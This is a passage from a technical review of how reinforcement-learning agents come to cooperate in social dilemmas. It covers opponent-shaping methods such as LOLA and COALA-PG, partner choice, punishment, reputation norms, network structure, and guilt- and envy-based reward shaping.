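At γ = 0.9 the limit is about 0.26, and at γ = 2/3 it is zero, so agents only just patient enough for tit for tat can't forgive at all without becoming exploitable. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes a strategy that avoids this trade-off by remembering two rounds. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, which used reinforcement learning to search for strong strategies with two rounds of memory, describes it as recovering from mistakes without becoming exploitable. Any such strategy would probably fail if errors were frequent enough. In the evolutionary simulations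 of *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), populations were much less likely to reach the cooperative equilibrium when error rates were higher.

### Agents that allow for their partner's learning

People designed most of these strategies, and ordinary learners rarely find them under harsh payoffs. One reason is that an ordinary learner treats its partner's behaviour as fixed. It learns that returning a favour lowers its immediate reward, but not that returning it will teach the partner to do more favours.

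Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built this effect into the learning rule. (The method is called LOLA, and "opponent" in this literature means any other agent.) Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected discounted rewards. An ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁ with θ₂ as it stands. A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁ as it will be after the partner has taken one naive learning step. For policies with one parameter each, the rule is

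change in θ₁ = δ [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

where δ is the agent's own step size and η the partner's. The first term is naive learning. In the second, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is what the agent gains if the partner's policy shifts, and the last factor is how much the agent's own policy changes the direction of the partner's learning.

In the donation game, the two terms can push agent 1 in opposite directions. Suppose agent 2 gives with probability p in each round, and agent 1 answers a share r of those gifts with a gift of its own one round later. Per round, agent 1 earns 3p − rp and agent 2 earns 3rp − p. With p and r both at 0.5, the naive term is −0.5, because agent 1 earns less when it answers more gifts. But a higher r also makes agent 2 raise p faster, by 3η for each unit of r, and agent 1 gains 2.5 for each unit by which p rises. The second term is therefore 7.5η. At η = 0.1 this is 0.75,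 which is more than the 0.5 lost, so agent 1 learns to give more. If agent 2 already gives every time, however, the naive term is −1 and agent 1 learns to give less.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 and a discount factor of 0.96, in which agents remembered only the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents that could calculate their rewards exactly averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 of full cooperation. Naive pairs averaged −1.98, close to the −2 of permanent defection. The researchers put the probability of playing tit for tat at 81.0% for LOLA agents and 20.8% for naive ones. A fifth of the naive pairs can't have been cooperating, though, since their average reward would then have been noticeably higher. When the agents had to estimate everything from sampled games, LOLA agents' probability of playing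 tit for tat fell to 66.4% and their average reward to −1.17.

A LOLA agent paired with a naive one earned −1.28, while its partner earned −1.54. An agent therefore did better by using LOLA, whether its partner used LOLA or naive learning. When one agent used a more elaborate version that assumed its partner was a LOLA agent, both agents did worse than two ordinary LOLA agents.

The other test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Leaving the other agent's coin is in effect giving up 1 point to spare it a loss of 2 (c = 1, b = 2). Naive agents picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this share fell to around 60% when they had to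 infer the other agent's policy from its moves.

### Why exploiting learners can lead to cooperation

LOLA is inconsistent because each agent assumes that it is shaping a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) notes that earlier work called this behaviour "arrogant", because the agents expect to influence others without adapting in return. This doesn't explain why two such agents would end up cooperating.

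Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) give a convincing answer in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. They first paired a learning-aware agent with naive learners in a prisoner's dilemma, and it learned to extort them, making cooperation worthwhile for them but on poor terms. In the donation example, an agent that reciprocates half of all gifts earns 2.5 a round, while a partner that always gives earns 0.5. The partner can't earn more by giving less. When two agents that had learned extortion were paired, each gave the other a reason to cooperate more, and both became cooperative.

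Whether agents learned to cooperate depended on the training population. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents reached robust cooperation, even when they started out always defecting, while groups made up only of learning-aware agents kept defecting. Meulemans and colleagues explain that agents need both kinds of partner, because they learn from naive ones that their behaviour can change someone else's and from learning-aware ones that extortion has limits. This also explains the results of LOLA, which simulates a naive learner that starts from the real partner's current policy. If the simulation runs for only a few steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, and the agents cooperate. After many steps it no longer does, and both agents try to extort each other and earn little.

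Meulemans and colleagues developed COALA-PG, a method for agents that learn from sampled games. Each agent is a recurrent neural network that observes many episodes in a row, so it can see its partner's behaviour change as the partner learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents cooperated with one another and extorted naive learners, without being told which kind they were facing. The same network failed to cooperate when trained with the update rule from M-FOS, an earlier method, because that rule gave the current episode too much weight relative to later ones.

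They also tested COALA-PG in a two-player version of Cleanup, in which agents can temporarily freeze each other by "zapping". When paired with each other, COALA-PG agents zapped less, shared the cleaning more evenly and earned more than agents trained with the earlier methods. Naive partners did more of the cleaning, but still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the other methods.

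### Working out who the partner is

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation with a much simpler method. Their agents are sequence models, networks that read the whole history of an episode before each move. Their weights stay fixed during an episode, but their behaviour can change as the history grows, which is called in-context learning.

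The researchers trained these agents by ordinary reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. The partner was another learning agent in half the episodes and a fixed strategy in the rest. Each fixed strategy was defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent had to infer from the moves which kind of partner it had. The learning agents converged to cooperation with two learning algorithms and ten random seeds.

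The agents converged to defection when they trained only against each other, and also when they were told at the start whom they were facing. In the second case, they already knew their partner's strategy and had no need to adapt during the episode, and an agent that doesn't adapt can't be influenced. To check this explanation, Weis and colleagues trained an agent against random strategies only, froze its weights, and let a new agent learn against it. The new agent learned to extort it. Two extortionists trained against each other then moved towards cooperation, as in the earlier work.

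An experimenter could easily destroy or create cooperation here accidentally, for example by adding a partner's identity to what the agents observe. The result also depends on mixing randomly drawn fixed strategies into the training, and it covers only the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used a program to discover the learning rule. After each match of 20 rounds, a separate network, trained over many simulated lifetimes, uses an agent's experience to update the agent's policy. Agents using the resulting method, DUOS, start every lifetime with a random policy. Over lifetimes of 50 matches in the prisoner's dilemma, two DUOS agents both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, and in 99.8% by the end.

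These rates are high, but they don't clearly show how selfish learners behave. When DUOS played against itself in training, which made up 40% of the initial mixture, Lee and colleagues gave both agents the average of their two rewards. An agent that keeps half of its own reward and gets half of its partner's is below the standard prisoner's dilemma's self-interest level of 0.6, so it does better by cooperating even without reciprocity. The deployed agents didn't share rewards, but their learning rule came from training in which agents did.

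DUOS came to exploit naive learners, whose results Lee and colleagues credited separately. By the end, the naive partner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. To test whether the final policy alone achieved this, the researchers replayed the lifetimes with that policy fixed from the first match. The partner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so DUOS had led it to cooperate by changing its own behaviour over the course of the matches.

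### Prudent or altruistic?

One could object that all these agents are prudent rather than altruistic. Foerster and colleagues write that LOLA agents "learn to cooperate out of self-interest". Learning-aware agents cooperate with partners that can respond to how they are treated and exploit those that can't. Weis and colleagues' agents learned the best response to each fixed strategy, which against an unconditional cooperator is to defect every time.

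The reply is that reciprocal altruism never required a motive beyond repayment, and that an agent that profits from helping has no reason to unlearn it. But it would be wrong to say that such an agent cares about its partner. A simple test would be to pair it with an agent that always cooperates and let it keep learning. If it helps only to be repaid, it should learn to stop, because its new partner will cooperate either way.

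Given the standard payoffs and the cooperation rates at the end of the DUOS experiment, the exploited naive learner earns about 0.6 a round, although always defecting would guarantee it at least 1. At that stage its help is unrepaid, even though it learns only from its own reward. When selfish learners show unrepaid altruism, manipulation by a partner is therefore a possible explanation to check, along with short training and poor exploration. Each lifetime ended after 50 matches, so it is unclear whether the naive learner would eventually have escaped exploitation.

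McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, find that selfish learning is unstable in most classical two-player repeated games if learning rules compete and selection acts on their long-run payoffs. A learner that tries to increase its own payoff at each step can therefore do poorly over a longer period.

### Information and computation

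Another objection, and a strong one against LOLA, was that learning-aware agents need knowledge or computing power that real agents lack. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists LOLA's weaknesses: it assumes that the partner's learning rule is known, relies on noisy estimates of higher-order derivatives, and considers only the immediate effect on the partner's learning. The drop from 80% to 60% in the Coin Game occurred when agents had to guess their partner's policy.

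Later methods need much less information once they are in use, but they need more preparation:

| Method | What the agent uses about its partner | What training requires |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | policy, payoffs and an assumed learning rule | no earlier training |
| LOLA with a fitted model | observed moves, payoffs and an assumed learning rule | no earlier training |
| COALA-PG | behaviour over many episodes | naive learners and other learning-aware agents |
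| In-context inference | behaviour in the current episode | random fixed strategies and other learning agents |
| DUOS | observed moves | simulated partners and exact values of both policies |

The objection about information is therefore much weaker, at least for two-player games, but the one about computation still applies. Lee and colleagues trained a version of DUOS only to play against itself, using 256,000 simulated lifetimes, and the M-FOS agents they compared it with were trained on about 2.8 million. An agent that meets a partner only once and has no simulator to practise in can't prepare like this.

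It is also uncertain how far these methods extend beyond small games. In the Coin Game, the rule DUOS discovered was practically the same as ordinary learning and didn't shape the partner. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes the method Advantage Alignment as suitable for more than two agents and for worlds they see only in part. An agent using it favours actions that benefit the others if recent play has gone better for it than expected, and actions that harm them if play has gone worse. But when Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce Advantage Alignment's published results, it failed their checks, and they left it out of their tournament. They name Harvest and Cleanup as worlds for future work.

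## Varying who meets whom and what they know of each other

The agents in the last section got back what they gave up by helping because the same two kept meeting. In a larger population, an agent often helps a stranger it may never meet again. It can still get back what it gave up if other agents treat helpers better than non-helpers. Researchers have tried to arrange this in three ways: letting agents choose their own partners, showing them one another's reputations, or having them play only with their neighbours.

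The same calculation applies to all three. Take the donation game with c = 1 and b = 3. Suppose an agent receives help in a share q₁ of its encounters if it is a helper, and in a share q₀ if it isn't. Helping pays when

(q₁ − q₀) × b > c

so here the gap must exceed 1/3. If some agents always help, the rest never do, and all of them meet at random, the gap is zero. It opens up when altruists meet other altruists more often than chance would have it, which biologists call assortment.

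In an evolving population, altruists can do well simply because they live among altruistic relatives, but such assortment alone isn't enough for a self-interested learner. The learner compares what it gets from helping with what it gets from not helping, and if its partners are generous whatever it does, it will learn to take their help and give nothing. For it to learn to help, others must choose it as a partner, or help it, because it helps.

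### Choosing a partner

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained Q-learners that could pick whom to play with. In each round, every agent picks a partner, which can't refuse, and the two play the prisoner's dilemma once, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. (This is the donation game with c = 1 and b = 3, plus one point for every game played.) Agents see everyone's last move and nothing else about their past. Each agent has one neural network for picking partners and another for playing, and both learn only from the agent's own payoffs.

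An agent that sees only its partner's last move has four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy that move, or do the opposite. Anastassacos and colleagues call copying "tit for tat", but it differs from the version in earlier sections because the agent is usually copying a move its partner made against a third party.

Over 14 runs, the populations typically went through four phases:

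| Phase | Starts around episode | What the agents learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | to defect, since they can't yet pick partners well and cooperating brings no later reward |
| 2 | 2,500 | to pick agents that have just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them |
| 3 | 5,000 | to defect against partners that have just defected, and to cooperate with cooperative ones |
| 4 | 15,000 | to keep to this rule, so that most games end in mutual cooperation |

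Defectors start the process by seeking out cooperators. In the second phase, agents with a cooperative record are picked so often that they play many more games than the others, and they earn about as much as defectors. Their strategy therefore survives long enough for some agents to learn to retaliate. After that, a cooperative record is no longer a reliable sign of an easy victim, because the agent may retaliate. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90% of the agents picked had cooperated in their last game. When the researchers paired agents at random instead, the agents learned to defect and never stopped.

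Once most agents retaliate, defecting loses more points than it gains. A defector gets one extra point now, but its next partner will defect in return. If it cooperates in that next game to repair its record, it gets 0 instead of 3, and it may also miss invitations in the meantime. The hard part is getting most agents to retaliate in the first place, and partner choice seems to matter mainly because it provides a way to do that.

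A weakness of the rule is that an agent that punishes a defector acquires a record of defection itself. Suppose everyone copies the partner's last move and one agent defects by accident. Its next partner defects against it while it cooperates, so the bad record passes to the partner and then from agent to agent indefinitely. An unconditional cooperator can remove the bad record by cooperating with the agent that has it, since that agent then cooperates too. Such a population therefore benefits from having some unconditional cooperators, and in the experiment their number stayed fairly steady from the second phase on.

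In the third phase, these unconditional cooperators earned the most because retaliators protected them and they never damaged their own records by retaliating. This gives each retaliator a reason to become an unconditional cooperator, but if all of them did, defectors could exploit everyone again.

The result also depends on how much agents explore. In the main runs, agents moved at random 5% of the time and chose partners at random 10% of the time. With more exploration, the population went through the phases faster but ended up less cooperative. With too little, it didn't reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

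### Adding punishment

Retaliators in these games only withhold cooperation. In a game with punishment, an agent can also give up some of its own reward to reduce another's. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023; journal version 2025) compares populations of learners with different combinations of punishment, partner choice and reputation. It distinguishes direct punishment, in which an agent punishes its own partner, from third-party punishment, in which an agent punishes another for an interaction it was not part of.

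In the donation game with c = 1, a fine of more than 1 point makes giving the better choice if defectors are certain to be fined. But suppose the fine is 2 points and the punisher loses 0.5 points by imposing it. Each fine then removes 2.5 points from the group, and an agent that leaves the punishing to others saves 0.5. If every agent does this, nobody punishes and defection returns. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, and the retaliators above face a version of it.

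Partner choice and reputation can make up for what an agent loses by punishing defectors. A game in which both agents give is worth 2 to each. If the punisher's improved reputation brings it one extra game of this kind for every four fines it imposes, it recovers its loss.

Dasgupta and Musolesi report that direct punishment promoted cooperation, and did so more effectively when combined with partner choice and reputation. Third-party punishment produced a higher share of cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. However, populations that used direct punishment earned significantly more reward, so choosing a system by its cooperation rate alone would have left the agents with less reward.

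The combination can also discourage cooperation, because agents that compete for partners may punish cooperators to damage a rival's standing. Whether they do so depends on how much it hurts their own reputation. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that many earlier models let agents punish only defectors, so this problem could not arise.

### Rules for good and bad names

A social norm, in this literature, is a rule that gives an agent a good or bad name after each act. The simplest norms look only at what the agent did. Others also take into account the name of the agent on the receiving end:

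| Norm | Helps a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a good agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | good | good | bad | bad |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | good | bad | good |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |

The last column matters most. Suppose all agents help those with a good name and refuse the others, and observers mislabel 1% of acts. Under Image Score or Shunning, an agent that refuses a bad recipient gets a bad name itself. Bad names spread until only half of all agents have a good name, and the rate of helping also falls to half. Rarer errors slow this decline but don't change the final level. Under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, an agent that refuses a bad recipient keeps its good name, so 99% of names are good at any time. The single visible move in the partner-choice experiment works like Image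 Score, which is why a bad record could pass from one agent to another there.

Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, tested such norms on 50 Q-learners, 45 in a majority group and 5 in a minority. The agents played the donation game with b = 10 and c = 1, and could base their actions on the other agent's reputation and on whether the two belonged to the same group. Acting, judging and recalling reputations each went wrong 1% of the time. Each simulation lasted 250,000 interactions and was repeated 50 times.

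Cooperation is the probability that a donor helps, and fairness is the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. The second measure is necessary because the minority is so small. If majority members helped only one another and minority members helped nobody, 81% of encounters would still involve help, but fairness would be zero.

Stern Judging sustained high levels of both cooperation and fairness. Smit and Santos also tested Stern Judging within groups and the more lenient Image Score between them. Agents could still learn to cooperate fairly under this mixture, but often only the majority ended up benefiting. Judging behaviour towards outsiders by a different standard can therefore lead to cooperation that excludes the minority from its benefits.

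The learning rule made learning easier by crediting the benefit of any help an agent received to that agent's own last act as a donor. Learners in other simulations have to discover this connection between giving and receiving. Recipients also gained ten times what donors gave up, so the experiment is a fairly mild test.

Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presents preliminary results for a population ten times as large. In that simulation, 500 Q-learners met at random for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and each saw its own reputation and its partner's. They learned to cooperate under the Stern Judging and Simple Standing norms but ended up defecting under Image Score and Shunning, as the calculation above would suggest.

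Both successful norms had a tipping point. At first, selective agents, which helped only those with a good name, competed with agents that always defected. Once enough agents had become selective, the population moved quickly to cooperation. As a rough calculation, suppose a share d of the population is selective and an agent receives one chance of help between its own turns as donor. By keeping a good name, the agent gains d × b and gives up c, so helping is worthwhile once d exceeds c/b, or 1/3 when b = 3. This calculation doesn't explain why Chiva Gil found that Stern Judging needed fewer selective agents than Simple Standing did.

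These results contradict Dasgupta and Musolesi, who write that reputation and partner choice have a negligible effect in large populations. They also cite an earlier study in which Q-learners failed to cooperate even under reputation systems that do well in theory, and conclude that reputation needs support from other mechanisms. Chiva Gil replies that outcomes depend heavily on the learning algorithm and on what agents observe. For example, updates that compensate for how rarely an agent tries an action made it easier to reach the tipping point. One success is enough to show that failure isn't inevitable, so the reply is persuasive to that extent. But a central system assigned all the reputations in this simulation, and Chiva Gil leaves gossip, disagreement and dishonest reports for later work.

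### When reputation becomes part of the reward

Three papers from 2026 use reputation differently, and their implications for selfish learners are easy to overstate. In each, agents play their four neighbours on a grid, and an agent's reputation rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, use payoffs of 1 + t, 1, 0 and −t, where t is the temptation to defect. Each agent learns from the reward

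(1 − r) × own payoff + r × neighbours' average payoff

where r, between 0 and 1, is the average reputation of its neighbours. An agent loses t by cooperating, while its neighbours' average payoff rises by (1 + t)/4. Cooperating therefore increases the reward when r is above 4t/(1 + 5t), which is 0.27 for t = 0.1 and 0.54 for t = 0.42.

In simulations with 10,000 agents, populations could reach full cooperation for values of temptation, t, up to 0.42. Near t = 0.47, some runs ended with about 80% cooperation and others with none, depending on whether clusters of cooperators survived the early stages. At higher temptations, cooperation always collapsed.

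Zhao and colleagues present this as cooperation without direct incentives, because reputation doesn't change the payoffs of the game. But it does change the reward that the agents try to maximise. When all of an agent's neighbours have a perfect reputation, its reward doesn't include its own payoff at all. The designers wrote this altruistic preference into the reward, although its strength depends on the agent's surroundings.

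In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded each agent with a weighted average of its payoff and its own reputation. More weight on reputation led to more cooperation, except at very low learning rates and at discount factors close to 1. This isn't surprising, since the agents in effect received a bonus for cooperating. Agents didn't react to each other's reputations, so a good reputation didn't protect an agent from exploitation.

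In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reputation also determines how often an agent explores by making random moves. With a baseline exploration rate of 2%, an agent whose reputation is 50 points below its neighbours' average (on a scale of 100) explores about 12% of the time, while one 50 points above explores 0.3% of the time. Agents with a bad reputation therefore get more chances to discover cooperation, and agents with a good one rarely defect by accident.

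Reputation-based exploration raised the level of cooperation. So did a rule that gave low-reputation agents a larger bonus for cooperating and high-reputation agents a larger penalty for defecting, and the two worked best together. Reputation was part of the reward in the main runs, but reputation-based exploration still helped when the researchers removed reputation from the reward.

That check is the best evidence here that reputation can help purely as information, but some of the extra cooperation may be random moves by defectors. An agent that makes random moves 12% of the time cooperates at least 6% of the time by chance. Agents in this model see only their own previous move, so they can't return a neighbour's help. Counting only the moves that agents rate best would show whether random moves account for some of the increase.

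Another problem is that an agent in this version of the game gets 0 against a defector whether it cooperates or not. When reputation had a moderate weight in the reward, about 60% of agents cooperated, in a pattern resembling a checkerboard of high-reputation cooperators and low-reputation defectors. In a perfect checkerboard, all of a cooperator's neighbours defect, so cooperating raises its reputation without lowering its payoff. Its neighbours benefit, but it isn't acting altruistically by the definition used here.

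### Meeting only neighbours

Networks limit whom an agent can meet. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 Q-learners on 300 different networks. Each agent played randomly assigned neighbours, saw the neighbour's last move, and learned from its own payoffs. Three standard recipes produced the networks:

| Network | How the links arise | Where mutual defection dominated | Where it was less common |
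|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | every pair has the same chance of a link | over 80% in all but one network with an average path below 2.5 | in sparser networks |
| Watts–Strogatz | four links per agent, some of them rewired at random | over 90% in some networks with an average path below 3 | below 60% where the path was above 3.5 |
| Barabási–Albert | newcomers favour well-connected agents, which creates hubs | over 80% in many networks with an average path below 2.5 | below 60% where the path was above 3 |

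Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two agents, averaged over all pairs. In the Erdős–Rényi networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents exceeded 0.2, or an average of about six neighbours per agent.

Son and colleagues give two reasons. First, an agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same strategy several times in a row, so it has less opportunity to learn that retaliators reward cooperation. They compare this to a lower discount factor. Second, defection needs fewer steps to spread through the population when paths are short.

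The evidence for the second reason comes from the Watts–Strogatz networks, where rewiring shortens the paths but keeps the average number of neighbours the same. But rewiring also breaks up groups whose members are all linked to one another, so path length may not be the cause. An experiment could vary either path length or the number of these groups while holding the other fixed. Mutual defection also has to be interpreted with care as a measure, since a network with little of it may contain a lot of one-sided exploitation.

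*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12 among 2,500 agents on a grid. The payoffs were 1.1, 1, 0 and −0.1. Each agent saw how many of its neighbours had cooperated, then chose one action towards all of them.

Cooperation peaked at about three neighbours, but even then agents cooperated only a little under a third of the time, alternating between about 6 steps of cooperation and 15 of defection. Agents with one neighbour cooperated only when exploring, and with twelve neighbours a typical spell of cooperation lasted a single step. Cooperation was negligible for any number of neighbours when the discount factor was 0.7 or lower.

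On Barabási–Albert networks, cooperation peaked at four neighbours, and the hubs hardly cooperated. In many models where agents imitate successful neighbours, by contrast, hubs sustain cooperation. A hub that learns for itself has little reason to cooperate, probably because it can't reward some neighbours and punish others, and no single neighbour's response affects its payoff much.

### Why more information can hurt

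Ku and colleagues interpret the number of neighbours as a measure of how much information an agent has. An agent with one neighbour can distinguish only two situations, which they think is too few for it to recognise when its cooperation will be returned. An agent with twelve neighbours can distinguish thirteen, but most of its neighbours usually defect, so it almost never sees nine or ten of them cooperate and has little chance to learn how to respond. Its estimates for these situations stay close to their random starting values. An agent with an intermediate number of neighbours has enough information to respond to its surroundings and enough experience of each situation to respond well.

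The effect of the learning rate supports this account. Faster learning reduced cooperation where agents had few neighbours and plenty of experience of each situation, but increased it where they had many neighbours and little experience.

However, the number of neighbours affects more than information. An agent with twelve neighbours can't refuse to help one defector without also refusing the eleven others. Having very few neighbours may also hinder cooperation. Each agent picks its neighbours at random from the nearest ones. If agents pick independently, an agent with one neighbour has only a one-in-four chance of being picked in return. Helping an agent that never responds can't benefit the helper. With four neighbours, all links are mutual, so part of the rise in cooperation may come from more links being mutual. The similar peak on the Barabási–Albert networks, where links are always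 mutual, suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

Son and colleagues varied information more cleanly. They let 32 agents choose partners, and changed how many of the others' past moves the agents could see and whether they could also see who the others were. Each setting had 20 runs:

| Past moves visible | Identity hidden | Identity visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperation spreads within 50,000 rounds | mutual cooperation in under 30% of games, and falling |
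| 5 or 10 | similar final level, but reached only after about 100,000 rounds | mutual cooperation in over 50% of games |

Longer records slowed cooperation because they helped defectors choose victims. An unconditional cooperator's record contains almost only cooperation, while a retaliator's usually contains some defections. A defector that sees ten moves can tell the two apart and target the unconditional cooperator. If it sees only one cooperative move, it can't, and the risk of meeting a retaliator discourages it.

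Knowing identities did more damage because cooperators then had more to learn than defectors did. Few agents choose to play with a defector, so it mainly meets the partner it picks and only has to learn to exploit that one. A popular cooperator meets many exploiters, and if it treats each identity separately, it has to learn to retaliate against each of them. When identities are hidden, it can learn a single rule for everyone with a bad record. Longer records reduced the damage, apparently because agents then relied more on behaviour and less on identity.

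Agents still reciprocated here when identities were hidden, because the public record showed how each partner behaved. Weis and colleagues' agents likewise defected when they knew from the start whom they were facing.

### Comparing the results

These experiments differ in how strongly they tempt agents to defect. The temptation ratio introduced earlier, which is 1 for the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, makes this visible:

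| Study | How agents meet | Temptation ratio | Cooperation does best with | Cooperation fails or suffers with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | partner choice | 0.5 | moderate exploration | random matching, or too little exploration |
| Son and colleagues | partner choice | 0.25 | hidden identities | visible identities and one-move records |
| Son and colleagues | networks | 0.25 | few neighbours and long paths | many neighbours and short paths |
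| Ku and colleagues | grid | 0.1 | about three neighbours | one neighbour, many neighbours, or a discount factor of 0.7 or less |
| Smit and Santos | random meetings with reputations | 0.11 | Stern Judging | a more lenient norm between groups, which can exclude the minority |

None of these studies tested partner choice or reputation at a ratio of 1, so it is unclear whether either would protect altruists there.

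Across the studies, learners need a reason to expect better treatment if they help. Partner choice brings helpers more invitations, and a good norm brings them a good reputation. Networks give learners such a reason least reliably, because an agent keeps the same neighbours however it behaves and benefits from helping only if those neighbours respond to it. This may be why Ku and colleagues found only modest cooperation even at a temptation ratio of 0.1, and found that it did not require the compact clusters of cooperators that sustain cooperation in models of imitation.

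The two studies disagree about the best number of neighbours. In Son and colleagues' networks, fewer was generally better, while Ku and colleagues found that three or four was best. This could be because Son and colleagues' agents meet one neighbour at a time and can respond to that neighbour's record, whereas Ku and colleagues' agents choose one action for all their neighbours. A useful next experiment would keep Ku and colleagues' grid and payoffs but let each agent choose a separate action for each neighbour. If cooperation then survived with twelve neighbours, the main problem would have been that agents couldn't single out defectors, rather than that they had too much information.

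## Changing the reward: concern for others and payments between agents

Reputation and partner choice change how others treat an agent, but in most of those experiments the agent still learns only from its own reward. An experimenter can also change the reward it learns from. Adding other agents' welfare to that reward gives the agent an altruistic preference, but one that comes from the designer. Experimenters can also let agents transfer reward to one another, so that a selfish agent helps in return for reward. It is unclear, however, why any agent would give reward to another.

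*Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a classification from social science that separates these cases. "Strategic" solutions, such as reciprocity, assume selfish agents and leave the game unchanged. "Structural" solutions, such as payments and penalties, change the rules. "Motivational" solutions assume that agents aren't entirely selfish.

### One formula for many preferences

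Most of the preferences that researchers have tried are versions of one formula. Agent i learns from

r′ᵢ = wᵢᵢ rᵢ + (sum over all other agents j of wᵢⱼ rⱼ)

where wᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives to agent j's reward. Psychologists describe a person's typical weights as a social value orientation. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, different weights lead to these choices:

| Preference | Weight on own reward | Weight on the other's reward | Facing a cooperator | Facing a defector |
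|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | defect | defect |
| Competitive | 1 | −1 | defect | defect |
| Equal concern | 1/2 | 1/2 | cooperate | cooperate |
| Purely altruistic | 0 | 1 | cooperate | cooperate |
| Inequity-averse, when ahead | 1 − β | β | cooperate if β > 0.4 | never ahead |
| Inequity-averse, when behind | 1 + α | −α | never behind | defect |

The last two rows describe a single agent whose weights depend on who is doing better. They come from a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999:

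uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n − 1) × (sum of the amounts by which others are ahead of i) − β/(n − 1) × (sum of the amounts by which i is ahead of others)

An agent with a positive β loses reward when it is ahead of others, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call guilt. Guilt is a form of altruistic preference because it puts a positive weight on the rewards of agents that are worse off. An agent with a positive α loses reward when it is behind, which they loosely call envy. This puts a negative weight on the rewards of agents that are better off, so envy on its own is a form of hostility.

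In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits a cooperator gets 5 while the other gets 0, and guilt reduces the exploiter's payoff to 5 − 5β. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each agent, so guilt prevents exploitation if β is above 0.4. But an agent that cooperates with a defector gets −5α, when it would get 1 by defecting too. Inequity aversion can therefore protect cooperation between two agents that already cooperate, but if both are defecting, it gives neither a reason to start cooperating.

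### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

In a Markov game, rewards arrive at different times. An agent that has just eaten an apple would look rich for one step if the formula compared only current rewards. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals, which fade by a factor d at each step:

e(now) = d × e(one step ago) + r(now)

Each agent can see everyone's running total. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β is much smaller than the 0.4 needed in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can be enough to make an apple not worth eating because the penalty recurs until the running total has faded. Suppose d is 0.96 and an agent that is already ahead of all the others eats another apple. It gets a reward of 1 immediately, followed by penalties that add up to 0.05/(1 − 0.96) = 1.25.

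Selfish agents failed to find good outcomes for the group in either world. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents did far better, but guilt worked only if most of the group had it. A guilty agent's penalty for free-riding depends on how many agents it is ahead of, so the penalty is small when few agents cooperate. Selfish agents can also exploit guilty ones. Envy didn't increase cooperation in Cleanup.

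In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it. Envy helped much more, and one envious agent in five was enough. An envious agent has a reason to fine anyone who overeats. If one rival's running total is 4 points above its own, the envious agent loses 5/4 × 4 = 5 points per step. Successfully fining the rival takes 1 point from the envious agent and 50 from the rival, which removes this penalty. The others learn to hold back, and the apples keep growing. However, the group loses so much reward to fines that its collective return is much lower than the number of apples it eats.

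Hughes and colleagues suggest that these preferences partly solve a learning problem. An agent that overeats gets its reward immediately, but the damage appears much later, and learning algorithms have trouble connecting the two. Guilt penalises the agent almost at once, and envy leads other agents to penalise it too. When the researchers delayed these signals, the benefit disappeared in both worlds, which suggests that the timing of the signals matters as well as the amount of concern.

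### Giving when nobody can repay

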